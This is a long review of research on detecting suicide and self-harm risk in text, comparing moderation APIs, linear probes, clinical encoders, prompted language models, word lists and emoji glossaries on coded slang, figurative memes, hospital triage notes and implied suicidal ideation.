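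Krishnan and colleagues attribute the API's fall to over-rating the less serious statements, but the API must also have missed some of the 135 high-severity ones. A detector that only over-rated statements would catch all 135, and its F1 couldn't fall below 0.50, the score for flagging all 405 statements in the set. To score 0.43, the API must have missed at least 24 high-severity statements, and that minimum assumes a false alarm on every other statement. If it raised false alarms on only the 90 Ideation statements, it missed about 73.

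The cut-offs may partly explain the misses, because the researchers chose them from scores on long Reddit posts. A long post gives a classifier more chances to find an alarming phrase, so the same level of risk may produce a lower score in a single sentence. Cut-offs that suit long posts would then be too high for short ones. Chatbot messages are often short, so a company that set its cut-offs using forum posts could miss risky messages even if users didn't change their vocabulary.

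Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) at Verily, a health technology company, also found that OpenAI's API missed many short messages. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* compares it with NVIDIA's safety classifier and Verily's own filter, a prompted language model. For the test, the researchers used language models to write 900 crisis messages and 900 ordinary ones about health, such as questions about appointments. They also used 794 human-written messages from an NVIDIA collection. Two clinicians labelled each set.

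| Detector | Recall, simulated messages | Specificity, simulated messages | Recall, NVIDIA collection | Specificity, NVIDIA collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily filter | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.859 |
| OpenAI moderation API | 0.419 | 0.999 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| NVIDIA classifier | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.907 | 0.886 |

The recall of 0.419 is a slightly unfair measure of OpenAI's detector, because the simulated crises included neglect and psychosis, which OpenAI's moderation policy doesn't cover. But the detector caught only 67.5% of the messages about suicide and 70.2% of those about self-harm. More than 90% of the crisis messages stated the danger explicitly, so coded language can't account for most of these misses.

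The Verily filter did best, but eight of the nine researchers work for Verily and own shares in it. Verily also produced the simulated messages on which the filter did well. On the NVIDIA collection, the filter's specificity fell from 0.992 to 0.859.

That fall in specificity matters when crises are rare. If 2% of messages showed a crisis, Nelson and colleagues project that 72% of the filter's alarms would be true at the higher specificity and 12% at the lower. They conclude that people would have to review the alarms, and that too many false ones would tire the reviewers. About 9% of the simulated crisis messages contained slang or disguised wording, but the researchers didn't report separate results for them.

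### What the forum posts can't tell us

The advantage of prompted models in the Krishnan study depends partly on one psychiatrist, who defined the levels, wrote the instructions and then rated the posts. Because the instructions came first, they weren't tailored to the ratings. Even so, they gave the language models this psychiatrist's view of severity, which the API didn't have. Two other psychiatrists agreed closely with the ratings, but they checked only 20 posts.

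Krishnan and colleagues also point out that the same language models were not tested with an instruction that names the clinical scale without defining its levels. The advantage could therefore come from the definitions or simply from using a general language model. Three versions of the instructions for Gemini differed by only about 0.02 in macro F1, but all three included the definitions.

The posts also came from a forum openly devoted to suicide and included no ordinary text, so the scores for high severity don't measure how well a detector would find a disclosure among homework questions and recipes.

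Most importantly for coded language, the study didn't test whether rewording a post would change the verdict. Some posts may well contain coded phrases, but the study doesn't count them, and people on such a forum have little need to hide the subject. The word counter had close to ideal conditions because it learned from posts from the same forum and week as the test posts. Its score of 0.858 doesn't measure how well it would work if the forum's members adopted a new word the following week.

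### Looking inside small language models

A prompted model's answer depends on both what it can detect in the text and how well it follows instructions. Researchers can bypass the answer by training a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, on the model's internal numbers.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a vector for every token. To build a probe, researchers record the vector for the last token of each post at one layer. They find a weight for each number in the vector so that the weighted total tends to be high for self-harm posts and low for others. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with (2, 1) for a self-harm post and (0, 3) for another post. Weights of +1 and −1 would give the self-harm post a total of 1 and the other post a total of −3. Because a probe just multiplies and adds, it can work well on new posts only if the model's processing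 has already made the difference easy to find.

In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained probes on every layer of four models, using two collections of social media posts. They measured each probe by AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | AUC, X-Sensitive (400 posts) | AUC, SH-Detection (600 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.703 | 0.923 |
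| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.808 | 0.952 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.804 | 0.972 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.817 | 0.969 |

The best layer was always the last or second-to-last. The models and method were the same for both collections, so the large gap between the columns must come from the posts and their labels. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros suggest that X-Sensitive contains more figurative language and that SH-Detection has cleaner labels.

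The errors on X-Sensitive fit that explanation. Most of the self-harm posts that the probes missed were figurative or were about news, legal matters or popular culture. The false alarms were mainly posts that promoted mental health, carried content warnings or described somebody else's crisis. These posts use many of the same words as real disclosures, which suggests that the probes were detecting the subject more than the writer's state of mind.

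The study doesn't test a word counter on the same posts, so it's unclear whether the scores above 0.92 reflect an understanding of meaning or whether SH-Detection contains so many plain words that any method would do well. A probe at a late layer can also work by detecting which words occurred, because that layer still carries this information.

The researchers also reduced each post to a single number, its position along the line from the average vector of the ordinary posts to that of the self-harm posts. The two groups overlapped more on this line in Gemma than in any other model, although Gemma's full probe had the highest AUC on X-Sensitive. Gemma's information about self-harm is apparently spread over many directions, so a company that monitored only one would miss some of it.

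All four models are small, with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The models behind the leading chatbots are far larger and may handle figurative posts much better, so the results are more relevant to the small models a company might use to scan every conversation.

### Young people's private messages

In *Triaging Casual From Critical*, Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues studied private Instagram messages that 151 people aged 13 to 21 had donated for research. Annotators had sorted 2,019 stretches of conversation into three categories: the writer's own self-harm or suicidal thoughts, another person's, and exaggerations such as "This homework is killing me!"

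DistilBERT, a small encoder, separated messages about self-harm or suicide from other messages with 99% accuracy. When the researchers removed keywords associated with the subject, accuracy fell to 88%. The error rate rose from 1% to 12%, although the researchers describe the high accuracy as "maintained". Recall slipped only from 0.98 to 0.95, so the encoder still caught nearly all the relevant messages. Precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80, which means it raised one false alarm for every four correct ones.

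Of the experiments compared here, this one comes closest to testing coded language, and the high recall is encouraging. But it removed words without replacing them. A harmless-looking substitute may point the encoder towards the wrong subject, while a gap gives it no evidence either way. The researchers based their keyword list on earlier literature, so some slang may also have stayed in the messages.

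The encoder did worse at classifying messages by whose distress they described and whether it was serious. Its accuracy across the three categories was 89% for single messages and 91% when given 15 to 20 consecutive messages. The extra context helped most with messages about other people, raising F1 from 0.82 to 0.92. For the writer's own disclosures, F1 rose only from 0.79 to 0.81, and the encoder still missed 21% of them.

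The most common error, 39 of the 83 that the researchers sorted by type, was classifying a real disclosure as an exaggeration. A friend's reply sometimes corrected this error. If the friend took the remark seriously and begged the writer not to do it, the encoder could use that reply as evidence. In a chatbot conversation, the only reply comes from the chatbot. If that reply wrongly treats the remark as an exaggeration, a detector that relies on it could make the same mistake.

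Qadir and colleagues don't report how the encoder did with people whose messages it hadn't trained on. They held out some messages for the final test, but they describe splitting the data by category, not by person. The encoder may therefore have been tested on teenagers whose way of joking it had already learned in training, and its accuracy could be lower with new people. The study's text also gives 1,262 disclosures and 498 exaggerations, but a table reverses the two numbers.

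The researchers acknowledge that the encoder may miss uncommon or new slang. It learned some informal expressions because they were frequent in the training messages, and a word counter would have learned them the same way.

### New hospitals, same events, different words

Hospital records allow a better test of transfer because researchers can train a detector in one hospital and try it in another. When a patient arrives at an emergency department, a nurse writes a brief *triage note* about the reason for the visit. Nurses have no reason to evade a filter, but their abbreviations and phrasing differ between hospitals.

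In *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?*, Chen, Conway and colleagues (2026) examined a word-based classifier from the Royal Melbourne Hospital in Australia. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.85 there but 0.78 at Latrobe Regional Health, which serves a largely rural area. They also identified the words and phrases most useful for recognising self-harm at each hospital. Of the 472 useful single words at Royal Melbourne, 213 were also useful at Latrobe, compared with only 136 of the 637 three-word phrases.

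The two hospitals' notes were much more alike in subject than in wording. When the researchers grouped the self-harm notes by meaning, every theme at Latrobe also appeared at Royal Melbourne. So the classifier probably lost accuracy largely because nurses described similar events in different words. Wording can't be the only difference, since Royal Melbourne's notes had ten themes that Latrobe's lacked, and its emergency department has a specialist mental health team.

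Several of the same researchers then compared word-based and meaning-based features in *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (Chen, Rajaram and colleagues, 2026). They gave the same kind of simple classifier different features of the same 79,235 notes from Royal Melbourne. The meaning-based features came from MiniLM, a small encoder that turns a whole sentence into 384 numbers.

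| Information given to the classifier | Area under precision-recall curve | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.832 | 0.769 |
| Sentence vector | 0.798 | 0.713 |
| Both | 0.859 | 0.783 |
| Both, plus a language model's evidence and reasoning | 0.896 | 0.841 |

Word counts alone beat the sentence vector alone. In notes from one hospital, a particular abbreviation can be a very reliable sign, and compressing the whole note into 384 numbers may blur it. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, so the sentence vector must have contained something useful that the word counts lacked. With a stronger encoder, the sentence vector might have beaten the word counts.

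The language model contributed in two steps before the final classification. It first screened every note, keeping those it judged to be about self-harm and those it was unsure about. This kept about 97% to 98% of the true cases and discarded more than 93% of all notes. It then picked out evidence in the remaining notes about what had happened and whether it was intentional, and explained its reasoning. The final classifier counted the words in some of that explanation as well as in the nurse's note.

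This combination may work because the language model describes differently worded notes in fairly uniform language. If one nurse writes an abbreviation and another writes the full phrase, the model's explanations of both notes can contain the same words, which a word counter can use. The language model wasn't accurate enough to make the final decision itself. Only 39% to 50% of its alarms were true, compared with 71% to 85% for the final classifier, which had learned from labelled notes which ones to flag.

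The researchers then tested detectors trained at Royal Melbourne on notes from Latrobe and from Sunshine Hospital, in a diverse part of western Melbourne. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. The first row comes from the earlier study, so its figures are only roughly comparable with the others.

| Detector trained at Royal Melbourne | Royal Melbourne | Latrobe | Sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
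| Word-based classifier | 0.85 | 0.78 | Not tested |
| ClinicalBERT, an encoder for medical text | 0.880 | 0.856 | 0.737 |
| Combination with a language model | 0.887 | 0.884 | 0.816 |

At Latrobe, the encoder lost much less performance than the word-based classifier, and the combination lost almost none. At Sunshine, the encoder's performance fell sharply, so a model that uses context can still depend on local habits in its training data.

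The combination probably scored lower at Sunshine because the notes there were harder to classify or less consistently labelled. When Chen and colleagues retrained its final classifier on Sunshine's own notes, the score rose only from 0.816 to 0.824, and they found that some false alarms looked like genuine cases. Local training raised precision more, from 0.71 with the Royal Melbourne classifier to 0.81. The Royal Melbourne classifier ranked the notes about as well as the local one, but its threshold was wrong for Sunshine.

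Hospitals can run this kind of system without sending records to an outside company. The University of Oxford's *Self-harm hidden in clinical notes* describes a freely available language model run on an NHS trust's own computers. In a test on 1,352 psychiatric notes, the model correctly identified 97% of those that contained no self-harm.

Self-harm is still easier to detect in triage notes than in a teenager's message. A patient may have hinted or used a private word, but the nurse has already asked what it meant and written down the answer in medical language.

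### What this implies about words and meaning

The hospital results support semantic detection more directly than the forum results do, because in the hospital data the wording changed while the events stayed broadly the same. They also give a reason to keep word counts. A word counter is quick and inexpensive, and it can be very accurate while people keep using the words in its training data. But a high score on familiar text doesn't show how far its accuracy will fall on new wording.

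A model's type also doesn't guarantee that it responds to meaning. ClinicalBERT uses context but still lost accuracy at Sunshine, and the probes falsely flagged posts that only shared vocabulary with disclosures.

Researchers could measure the effect of coded wording by taking posts that a psychiatrist has already rated, replacing only the plain phrases with coded ones, and checking that human readers still give the same rating. Any change in the detector's output would then come from the wording. The test should include coded phrases invented after the model was trained, since results on familiar ones would mostly show whether they were in its training data.

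## Whether language models can decode slang, emoji and figures of speech

A language model can decode a coded expression if it learned the meaning in training, where the expression appeared often enough, or if it can infer the meaning from the surrounding words. A model that has only seen "the kettle's on" in connection with tea might still infer from the rest of a conversation that one friend is asking another to ring. A filter must also act on that meaning without being told that the text contains a code. Most experiments test only the decoding, and researchers usually tell the model that there is something to decode.

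### GPT-4 and the vocabulary of 2022

Fillies and Paschke (2024), in *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, asked GPT-4 to decode 69 terms that TikTok creators were using in 2022. GPT-4 wouldn't give an answer for one emoji. Of the other 68 terms, it decoded 54 (79.4%) without seeing them in a sentence.

| How the term disguises its meaning | Terms | Decoded |
|---|---|---|
| Respelling that isn't a real word | 17 | 17 |
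| Respelling that is a different real word | 5 | 3 |
| Abbreviation | 5 | 5 |
| Emoji | 20 | 12 |
| Paraphrase, such as "unalive" | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary word with a new meaning | 7 | 5 |
| Phrase that sounds similar | 11 | 9 |

Only four of the terms were about suicide or self-harm, and GPT-4 decoded all four.

Fillies and Paschke then retried the 14 missed terms, adding an example sentence for each, and GPT-4 decoded 13. That brought the total to 67 of 68, or 98.5%. That total assumes that a sentence would never have misled GPT-4 about a term it had already decoded, which they didn't test. Some of the sentences also contained strong clues to the term's meaning. One term stood for homophobia, and its sentence described a "statement towards gay people", so a reader could probably have guessed the meaning with the coded word blanked out.

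The instructions also helped GPT-4 by describing the kind of disguise to expect, such as a phrase that sounds like the real one. Fillies and Paschke had refined the instructions for each kind of disguise until GPT-4 decoded more than half of the terms, so they had partly fitted the instructions to the test.

The terms were also about two years old, and the press had written about them. Fillies and Paschke suggest that this coverage may explain why GPT-4 could interpret them, and that the model might do worse on newer terms. A term's age matters most for emoji and for ordinary words with a new meaning, because a model can't decode them from their form. It matters less for respellings, which still resemble the original word.

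### Slang that a model may not know

Studies of slang have had similar results. According to *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025), earlier work found that GPT-4 could detect slang about as well as encoders trained for the task. However, *Slang Context-based Inference Enhancement via Greedy Search-Guided Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) says that models trained on older text have limited ability to guess what a slang term means. Both can be true if the models mostly recognise slang that was in their training data.

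Context can make up for some missing knowledge. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) asked several models to define queer slang terms used in 1,024 sentences. The models did worse than people could, and worse still without the sentence or without being told which community the slang came from. In a hand-checked sample, context eliminated completely wrong definitions, but some definitions still missed cultural nuances. A partly correct definition may be enough for a filter to recognise that a message is about self-harm, but not to judge how serious it is.

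Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, compared models with people on 100 expressions used by children born since 2010. They scored each group on whether it knew what an expression meant, how its meaning varied between platforms, and whether it could be harmful.

| Group | Meaning | Context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 11–14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
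| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Professional moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Claude | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 58% | 42% | 33% |

Every model did much worse at recognising harm than at explaining the expression, even though its instructions were to look for safety concerns. The adults had the same problem, and Claude did slightly better than the moderators at recognising harm. So knowing roughly what a word means is only part of what a human or machine moderator needs.

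The children's lead comes partly from the scoring, because the researchers judged the models against interpretations that children had approved. The groups also did different tasks. The children saw screenshots and explained expressions in their own words, while the models got only the expression. The models' "context" score therefore measures what they knew about different platforms, not whether they could follow a conversation.

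Most of the expressions concerned games, status and mockery, so the results may not carry over to self-harm. One acronym had changed from a harmless phrase into an encouragement to self-harm. On acronyms whose meaning had shifted like this, the models were right 32% of the time and the moderators 28%. All four models are now several generations old. Current models probably know far more of these expressions, but children have had time to invent new ones.

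### Glossaries as a repair

If a model can't decode a term, a company can supply the meaning. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026) tested this on Reddit comments with four small open models. Each model received a comment, the two comments before it where available, and glossary entries for any slang terms the comment might contain. It then classified whether the writer had used each term in its slang sense.

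This arrangement suits ordinary words with a second meaning. If the glossary listed "kettle" as a word some people use to ask for a call, the model could distinguish those requests from messages about making tea, whereas a keyword filter would have to flag both or neither.

Small models can make mistakes even when given the glossary. The researchers had to remove terms that a model reported but that weren't in the comment or the glossary. A simple text search catches that kind of error, but not the choice of a wrong meaning for a term that does appear.

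A good word list can identify suicide-related language better than a language model. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) collected what teenagers typed on their phones, including messages and web searches. They adapted existing lists of suicide-related phrases to the way teenagers write, then tested the new list on 171,468 entries from 22 teenagers. Trained raters had judged 749 of these entries to be suicide-related.

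The list and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model given a few examples, both caught 86% of the suicide-related entries. But 57% of the list's alarms were correct, compared with 36% of the model's. That means roughly 490 false alarms for the list and 1,150 for the model. Older lists that weren't designed for teenagers did worse than both.

The list had one advantage in this comparison, because Bloom and colleagues developed it on other entries from the same groups of teenagers. A stronger model, or the same model with the list as a glossary, might have done better. Still, the result suggests that a language model won't always beat a word list, since an up-to-date list contains knowledge that a small model may lack.

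Keeping such a list up to date also takes work. In the study of children's slang, parents recognised only 31% of expressions less than three months old, so a company that relies on adults to update its glossary will probably add new terms late.

Jokes about suicide counted as suicide-related, so neither detector had to determine whether the teenager was in danger. Staff read all 8,247 entries that the list had flagged in one group and judged 53% to be about suicide. They estimated that 20.2% of these were jokes or exaggerations and only 14.5% expressed, in earnest, the writer's own active and current suicidal thoughts or behaviour. These figures suggest that about one in thirteen flagged entries was of that most urgent kind. Others were still important, such as those expressing passive ideation or worry about a friend.

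The study's paraphrased examples also include coded words for suicide in what read like personal messages, one of them about calling a therapist. Public moderation can't be the immediate reason for using code in a private message, so habit or a wish to soften the subject seems more likely.

### A table of emoji meanings

A glossary can cover emoji as well as words. In *Just a Scratch*, Ghosh, Singh and colleagues (2025) compiled a table of 100 emoji that gives each one's usual meaning, a possible meaning in talk of self-harm, and how likely it is to appear in casual and in serious remarks. If a forum used an umbrella emoji to mean a bad night, for example, the table would list both "rain" and "a bad night" as meanings.

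They also built a collection of 5,206 posts, 4,206 from Reddit and 1,000 written by ChatGPT. Annotators classified 2,499 posts as self-harm and 2,707 as not. They also marked passages in the posts as *casual mention*, such as an exaggeration about a bad day, or *serious intent*, meaning real distress or thoughts of self-harm.

Ghosh and colleagues tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them adapted to mental health. The table gives the models' F1 scores for deciding whether a post was about self-harm.

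| Method | Llama 3 | Mental-Alpaca | MentalLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Instructions and a few examples | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on the posts | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Trained on the posts, with the emoji table | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Trained on the posts and the marked passages | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Trained on both, with the emoji table | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

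Llama 3 gained 14 points from the first row to the last, but 9 of those came from ordinary training on labelled posts. The emoji table added between 1 and 4 points, depending on the model and the training. Nobody tried giving the table to a model that hadn't been trained on the posts, which would be the easiest way for a company to use it.

In this collection, the marked passages nearly determine whether a post is labelled as self-harm, so they may teach a model less than they seem to about the difference between a joke and a disclosure. Every post that wasn't about self-harm contained a passage marked as a casual mention, but only 34 of the 2,499 self-harm posts did. Passages marked as serious intent appeared in 2,488 self-harm posts and in none of the others. Checking only for a passage marked as serious would therefore classify 5,195 of the 5,206 posts correctly, or 99.8%.

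The models didn't see these marks during the test and had to find the passages themselves, so the marks didn't give away the answers. But the extra task is almost the same as the main one, and it may have helped simply by showing the models which words justified each label. The collection has very few posts in which someone jokes about homework killing them and then seriously says they want to die, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a model can tell the two apart within one post.

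The emoji themselves are another shortcut. One appeared 1,337 times in self-harm posts and 56 times in the rest, while another appeared 3 times in self-harm posts and 721 times in the rest. A model could learn these associations without understanding how an emoji changes a sentence. When the researchers moved or swapped emoji in a fifth of the training posts that had them, F1 fell by 2.5%. The drop shows that the models relied on emoji, but not whether they understood them or had only learned these associations. Ghosh and colleagues had also drawn some of the 100 emoji from the collected posts, so the table may suit those posts better than posts from another platform.

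A fixed table of emoji also goes out of date, as a word list does. This one covers meanings from 2010 to 2024, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that meanings change. If the forum replaced its umbrella with a teapot, the table would still mark the umbrella as a warning sign. Converting emoji to words doesn't solve the problem either. Qadir and colleagues replaced each emoji in teenagers' Instagram messages with its standard name before training their classifiers. That would turn the umbrella into the word "umbrella", and the model would still have to infer the private meaning.

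Some of the remaining errors did not involve coded language. Two of the three models classified a post as not about self-harm, although the writer said plainly in the first sentence that they were struggling with self-harm again. MentalLlama's explanation was that the post contained no explicit references to self-harm. The post also had hopeful tags about recovery, which may have outweighed the plain statement.

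### How automatic euphemism discovery works

Writing a glossary by hand requires someone to notice each new term. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to search for new terms automatically, based on the fact that a substitute tends to appear in the same kinds of sentence as the word it replaces.

Suppose a baking forum bans "butter" and "margarine", and its members start writing "sunshine" for butter. The method first trains BERT, a language model that can fill in missing words, on the forum's posts. It then takes three steps to find candidates:

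1. It collects every sentence that contains a banned word and blanks the word out.
2. It asks BERT to fill each blank and keeps the sentence only if a banned word is among the first five guesses. "Melt the ___ and stir in the flour" would probably stay. "Why is ___ so expensive?" would go, because almost anything could fill the gap.
3. For each sentence it has kept, it looks up the probability that BERT gives to every word in its vocabulary. It adds up each word's probabilities across the sentences and ranks the words by their totals.

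With invented probabilities for two sentences, the ranking might look like this:

| Word | "Melt the ___ and stir in the flour" | "Spread the ___ on warm toast" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunshine | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| jam | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| bicycle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The method finds words that fit the same contexts, and some of them are just related words. It ranks "sunshine" first, but "jam" is close behind because people spread jam on toast too.

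Next, the method has to determine what "sunshine" means. It collects the sentences containing the word and blanks it out. One classifier discards sentences that aren't about the banned subject, such as "We had ___ all weekend". Another, trained on sentences with a known banned word blanked out, predicts which banned word belongs in each gap. If it predicts "butter" for 60 of the 80 remaining sentences and "margarine" for 20, the method selects "butter" as the probable meaning of "sunshine".

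Zhu and colleagues tested this on posts about drugs, weapons and sex. For each subject, between 40% and 45% of the top 20 candidates were on published lists of euphemisms, as were between 19% and 36% of the top 100. These figures are somewhat too low because the lists were incomplete. The researchers checked ten supposed errors in the drug results and judged only five to be real.

Matching a euphemism to its meaning was harder. The first guess was right 20% of the time for drugs, which had 33 possible meanings, and about a third of the time for weapons and sex, which had fewer. That is far better than chance, and a company could use the method to draw up a shortlist of terms. But moderators would have to check every suggestion, and it would be reckless to block terms without that review.

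The method needs a large collection of posts and a list of plain words to start from. The smallest of the three collections had 310,898 posts. It also needs people to keep using the plain words in similar sentences. A platform that deletes every post containing a plain word without keeping copies loses the posts that the method learns from.

The method can propose only words already in BERT's vocabulary. It could therefore find an ordinary word with a new meaning, like "sunshine", but probably not a coinage like "unalive" or a whole phrase. A term also has to become fairly common before BERT can learn how people use it, so the method will always be somewhat late, and it would never catch a code that only two friends share, such as the remark about the kettle. The drug posts covered almost ten years, and the test didn't measure how long the method would have taken to find a new term.

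Zhu and colleagues didn't test their method on self-harm, and there is reason to expect worse results. In preliminary tests on hate speech, the method produced many false matches. They attribute these to people using slurs loosely, whereas a drug name usually refers to one drug. People may also use a coded word for self-harm loosely, to mean an injury, a suicidal thought or just a terrible day.

Unlike a word list, the method works from whole sentences, which makes it harder to evade. People would have to change the context as well as the word, and their readers might then not understand them, a trade-off that Fillies and colleagues describe.

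### Understanding a dark joke and judging its severity

Figures of speech cause a different problem, because a model may recognise the figure and still misjudge what it conveys. *FigSIM* (Chen, Carrotte and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,049 memes from a Reddit forum for memes about suicide. Annotators labelled each meme separately for figurative language (metaphor, pun or double meaning, and irony or sarcasm) and for severity. The severity labels followed the Columbia scale, from no suicidal content through a wish to be dead to attempts, with an added level for death. Only 146 memes contained no figure of speech.

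The researchers tested 16 models on 208 of the memes. The table gives macro F1 for some of them.

| Model | Figurative language | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| MentalBERT, using only the text | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 mini, with examples | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without examples | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with examples | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Claude was the best at identifying figures of speech but only middling at rating severity, while Gemini was the reverse. Examples raised Gemini's severity score from 0.66 to 0.72 but lowered Claude's score for figures of speech from 0.70 to 0.67. Identifying figures of speech and rating severity seem to be different skills, and an instruction that improves one may not improve the other.

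The models tended to rate the most severe memes too low, especially when the meme was figurative. They did this even when they had correctly identified the figure of speech. The problem was most noticeable with metaphors, though there were few of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that part of the difficulty is judging how severe an expression is after recognising it as indirect.

Another explanation is that the models sometimes classified memes as jokes, while the annotators assumed that a meme expressed its maker's feelings unless it indicated otherwise. Chen and colleagues warn that the labels aren't clinical judgments. A model that classified a sarcastic meme about a suicide attempt as mostly sarcasm would have received a lower score, even if it was right about the person who posted it. The annotators agreed only moderately on figurative language (kappa 0.56) and somewhat better on severity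 (0.65).

A filter still needs to allow for the possibility that a joke about self-harm is sincere. A model that dismisses messages it recognises as ironic will miss people who joke because they can't bring themselves to talk about self-harm plainly, while one that takes every joke literally will add to alarm fatigue.

### When nobody announces the code

Nearly all these decoding tests tell the model what to look for, by asking for a hidden meaning, supplying a glossary or naming the subject, whereas a filter that checks ordinary messages usually gets no such warning. Even *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, which asked models whether a Chinese review contained coded language at all, defined coded language and gave examples in its instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, a small Qwen model was right most often when it flagged a review, and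 DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance.

Chen and colleagues also ran the memes through three moderation tools, from Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. The tools flagged between 39% and 62% of memes about suicidal ideation as self-harm content, but only 24% to 31% of those expressing a wish to be dead. Microsoft's tool flagged memes expressing a wish to be dead slightly less often than memes with no suicidal content at all. Among memes of the same severity, it also tended to score figurative ones lower than literal ones. These results suggest that the tools respond less to passive and figurative expressions, though the percentages aren't error rates because nobody had decided which memes the tools should flag.

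Zhu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a coded word. They took 1,000 sentences on each of their subjects, replaced the plain term with a euphemism, and scored both versions with Perspective, Google's tool for detecting toxic comments. The average score fell from 0.209 to 0.178 for drugs and from 0.612 to 0.522 for sex, but hardly changed for weapons. Nothing else in the sentences changed, so the euphemisms caused the drops. The average drops are small, though the scores of a few sentences may have fallen much further, and Perspective measures rudeness rather than danger.

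A warning about possible codes can help a model use what it already knows. In *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), telling GPT-5.5 to expect disguised characters in Chinese text raised its accuracy on one kind of disguise from 66.7% to 76.8%, but for most other combinations of model and disguise, accuracy changed little or fell. GPT-5.5 had the same knowledge with and without the warning, so some of its errors must have come from not looking for a disguise. A company could add such a warning to its filter's instructions at almost no cost, but it would have to check how many harmless messages the filter then flags.

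## Whether models infer risk that the speaker never states

A warning about possible codes doesn't help with a message that contains none. "I've found the dog a new home, cleared my desk and paid my brother back" contains no coded words, and each statement is harmless on its own. Together they can be worrying because people who are thinking about suicide sometimes put their affairs in order, though the writer may only be about to move abroad. A friend who knew that the writer had been low might ring at once.

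Inferring unstated risk is a different task from decoding. "Unalive" means much the same thing whoever types it, so a detector can look it up. The sentence about the dog could come from someone at risk, a novelist drafting a scene, or a worried friend who has pasted in a message and wants advice, and the text alone doesn't show which. Someone who mentions the dog to a chatbot may not even mean it as a hint.

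### Texts written to imply suicidal thoughts

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, tested chatbots on about 1,200 texts that suggest suicidal thoughts indirectly. GPT-4 wrote all of them from instructions based on psychological theory. Each text combines a source of stress, a distorted habit of thought, and an association between the speaker and life or death. The researchers took these associations from a test that measures how quickly people pair words about life or death with themselves and with others. For example, a speaker might have lost a job, believe that one rejection proves permanent failure, and feel that life belongs to other people.

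Eight models replied to each text in two runs. In one run, the researchers told the models to respond naturally, as a person would. In the other, the researchers added a hint that the writer seemed to be going through something difficult, without mentioning suicide. For comparison, the models replied to 309 Reddit posts that stated suicidal thoughts openly.

GPT-4 scored each reply, giving up to 20 points each for empathy, connection, practical support, reducing hopelessness and offering hope. It also rated a reply as suitable only if it accepted the writer's feelings, avoided deepening their distress, went beyond generic reassurance, avoided encouraging reliance on AI, and clearly encouraged the writer to seek help from professionals or other people. The table gives the share of replies that met all five conditions.

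| Model | Implied, no hint | Implied, with hint | Stated, no hint | Stated, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78% | 92% | 93% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 62% | 96% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B version | 43% | 44% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31% | 56% | 42% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31% | 49% | 31% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 22% | 40% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12% | 34% | 66% | 84% |
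| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 22% | 41% | 44% |

Most of the unsuitable replies were kind but incomplete. Without the hint, the models averaged 71 to 84 out of 100 on the implied cases and scored highest on empathy. For six of the eight models, fewer than 2% of replies scored below 60, which the researchers count as harmful. The replies were weakest when the speaker linked themselves with death, the pattern Li and colleagues consider most predictive of suicidal behaviour.

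They conclude that the models mainly fail to recognise implied risk, because the hint helped when the risk was implied but made little difference when the writer stated it. DeepSeek-R1 fits that explanation. It replied suitably to 96% of the posts that stated the risk, so it could write a suitable reply when it recognised the risk. But on the same kind of post, the hint also raised GPT-3.5's score from 31% to 59% and Llama 70B's from 66% to 84%. Since those posts already stated the risk, the hint must have changed how these two models responded to it.

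The test also never asked the models whether the writer was at risk. It inferred recognition from their replies, which don't always show whether a model recognised the risk. A chatbot that asked directly about suicide but didn't suggest any source of help would fail, and one that recommended a counsellor to everybody could pass without detecting any risk. The scoring is also strict. In one published example, a clinically trained rater gave a reply 57 out of 100, which would count as harmful, yet called it "suitable but limited".

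A more serious weakness is that the collection has no harmless texts. Researchers would need equally gloomy texts about debt or rejection, by writers who were not suicidal, to tell whether a model infers suicidal thoughts or just responds to misery. Without them, the test can't measure false alarms, and the hint may have raised the scores simply by making the models recommend help more often.

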